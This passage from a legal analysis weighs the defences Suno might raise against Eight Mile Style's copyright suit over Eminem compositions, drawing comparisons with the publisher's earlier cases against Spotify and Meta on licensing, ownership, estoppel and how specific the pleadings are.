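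McMillion's order does not discuss the charge. The number of suits is weak evidence about the merits of any one, since companies often use famous songs and suing is part of a publisher's job. The publisher's record matters more when it helps prove something specific. Trauger, for example, used Eight Mile Style's prompt suits against other infringers as evidence that it must have noticed Spotify's use of its songs. Suno could make the same argument about when Eight Mile Style learned of Suno's copying.

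### A licence defence and a fair use defence

Much of the work in the Spotify case went into finding out which company could license the songs and what it had agreed to, and the same will probably be true of the Meta case as it continues. Those questions matter less against Suno, because its known defence, fair use, requires no licence. Trauger and McMillion did not rule on fair use, so their decisions do not help predict whether it covers Suno's training.

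In its 2013 suit against Facebook, Eight Mile Style described itself as "extremely selective and deliberate" in licensing Eminem's songs and said that it commanded significant payment for them. Suno could cite this selectivity to argue that the publisher would never have sold it a licence and so lost no fee, while the publisher would prefer to emphasize the payment its licences command.

The publisher also argued that Meta's licences for other companies' songs proved Meta knew it needed one for Eminem's. That argument is weaker against Suno, which collected much of its training data before it had a licence from Warner.

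### Ownership and control of the songs

Suno may ask Eight Mile Style to prove its ownership more precisely than it has in public. The Meta complaint says in one place that the two plaintiffs co-own the 243 compositions and in another that Eight Mile Style "owns and exclusively administers" them. The publisher also says that all of them are registered with the Copyright Office. Registration can help prove ownership, but it does not settle who has acquired or transferred rights since.

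Only an owner of an exclusive right can sue over its infringement. In *DRK Photo v. McGraw-Hill* (2017), the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by a photo agency that had only a non-exclusive right to license the pictures. If Eight Mile Style had transferred the reproduction right to Bridgeport, and not just the job of licensing it, Suno could argue that Bridgeport was the proper plaintiff. That argument seems unlikely to defeat the case, because Trauger thought Eight Mile Style had a strong infringement claim apart from estoppel. But the Spotify and Meta suits covered 242 and 243 compositions, so a court may not have examined the 26 extra songs in the Suno suit even this closely.

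Shared ownership could also give Suno a partial licence defence. A co-owner of a song can usually grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the other owners, as long as it shares the income with them. If another publisher owned part of "Stan" and licensed the whole song to Suno, Suno could claim permission for its later uses. There are no reports of such a licence, and publishers often license only their own shares. Such a licence would not normally end Eight Mile Style's claims over earlier copying.

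Confusion over who administers the songs should help Suno less than it helped Spotify, because Suno has not said that it tried to license them from anyone. The confusion could matter to the claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher, since Eight Mile Style may have to show that YouTube used the cipher with the copyright owner's authority. Trauger found that Kobalt had granted licences to use the songs in videos, so Kobalt's records might show whether YouTube had a licence for the songs and on what terms.

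### Delay

Suno could try to argue estoppel from the publisher's delay. The labels sued Suno in June 2024, and it filed its fair use defence on 1 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*. In that case, Suno described collecting nearly every music file of decent quality on the open internet. A publisher that watches for infringement would have had good reason to suspect that Suno had its songs. Eight Mile Style sued 27 months after Suno's answer, and there is no report of an earlier warning. Suno could argue that it could easily have left the 269 songs out of its later models if Eight Mile Style had objected in 2024.

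The Ninth Circuit uses much the same four-part test for estoppel as Trauger did, but Suno would struggle with the last two parts. Spotify thought it had a licence, and the publisher kept accepting royalties without correcting the mistake. Suno has not claimed that it made any such mistake or paid Eight Mile Style anything.

Suno also kept training new models after the largest record companies sued it, so it is hard to argue that a much smaller publisher's silence led it to continue.

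### Lack of specifics

Suno raised this objection without success in *Justice v. Suno*. That case involved only eight songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno seeks to dismiss key claims in artist lawsuit*. Suno stressed that the plaintiffs had found no similar outputs despite continuous access to its tool, according to MLex's *Suno files reply in support of dismissing US copyright claims* (2025).

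Eight Mile Style's amended complaint against Suno should be harder to attack on this ground. Its 108 examples reportedly link Suno's outputs to 26 works, while the Meta complaint gave details for only two songs and McMillion still accepted it as sufficient notice.

Her reasoning fits the claim over training better than the claim over outputs. Eight Mile Style accused Meta of putting the whole catalogue in its libraries, much as it accuses Suno of collecting it all for training. Lee's ruling in the Strike 3 case also helps the training claim. Meta objected that the plaintiff had to allege that its films were used to train specific AI models, but Lee let the direct infringement claim proceed. On outputs, a judge could decide that the examples support a claim over the 26 works and ask for more detail about the rest.

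The examples would protect the publisher less at summary judgment or trial, where it can no longer rely on allegations about the other 243 songs.
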